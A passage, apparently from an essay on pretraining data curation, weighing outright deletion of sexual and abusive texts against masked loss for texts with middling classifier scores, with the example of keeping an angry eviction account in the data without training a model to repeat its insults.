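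Developers still combine deletion with later training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of sexual content and personal data from the pretraining corpus, followed by separate safety training. Deletion may well be the best treatment for mass-produced sexual advertisements, since they contain little testimony and plenty of other text can replace them.

The case for deletion is weaker for texts with middling scores, because harmless and abusive texts overlap most there. A developer could delete only the highest-scoring texts and use masked loss for those in the middle. The angry account of an eviction would then stay in the training data, but the model would not be trained to produce its insults. A mistake by the classifier would also do less harm than it does now.
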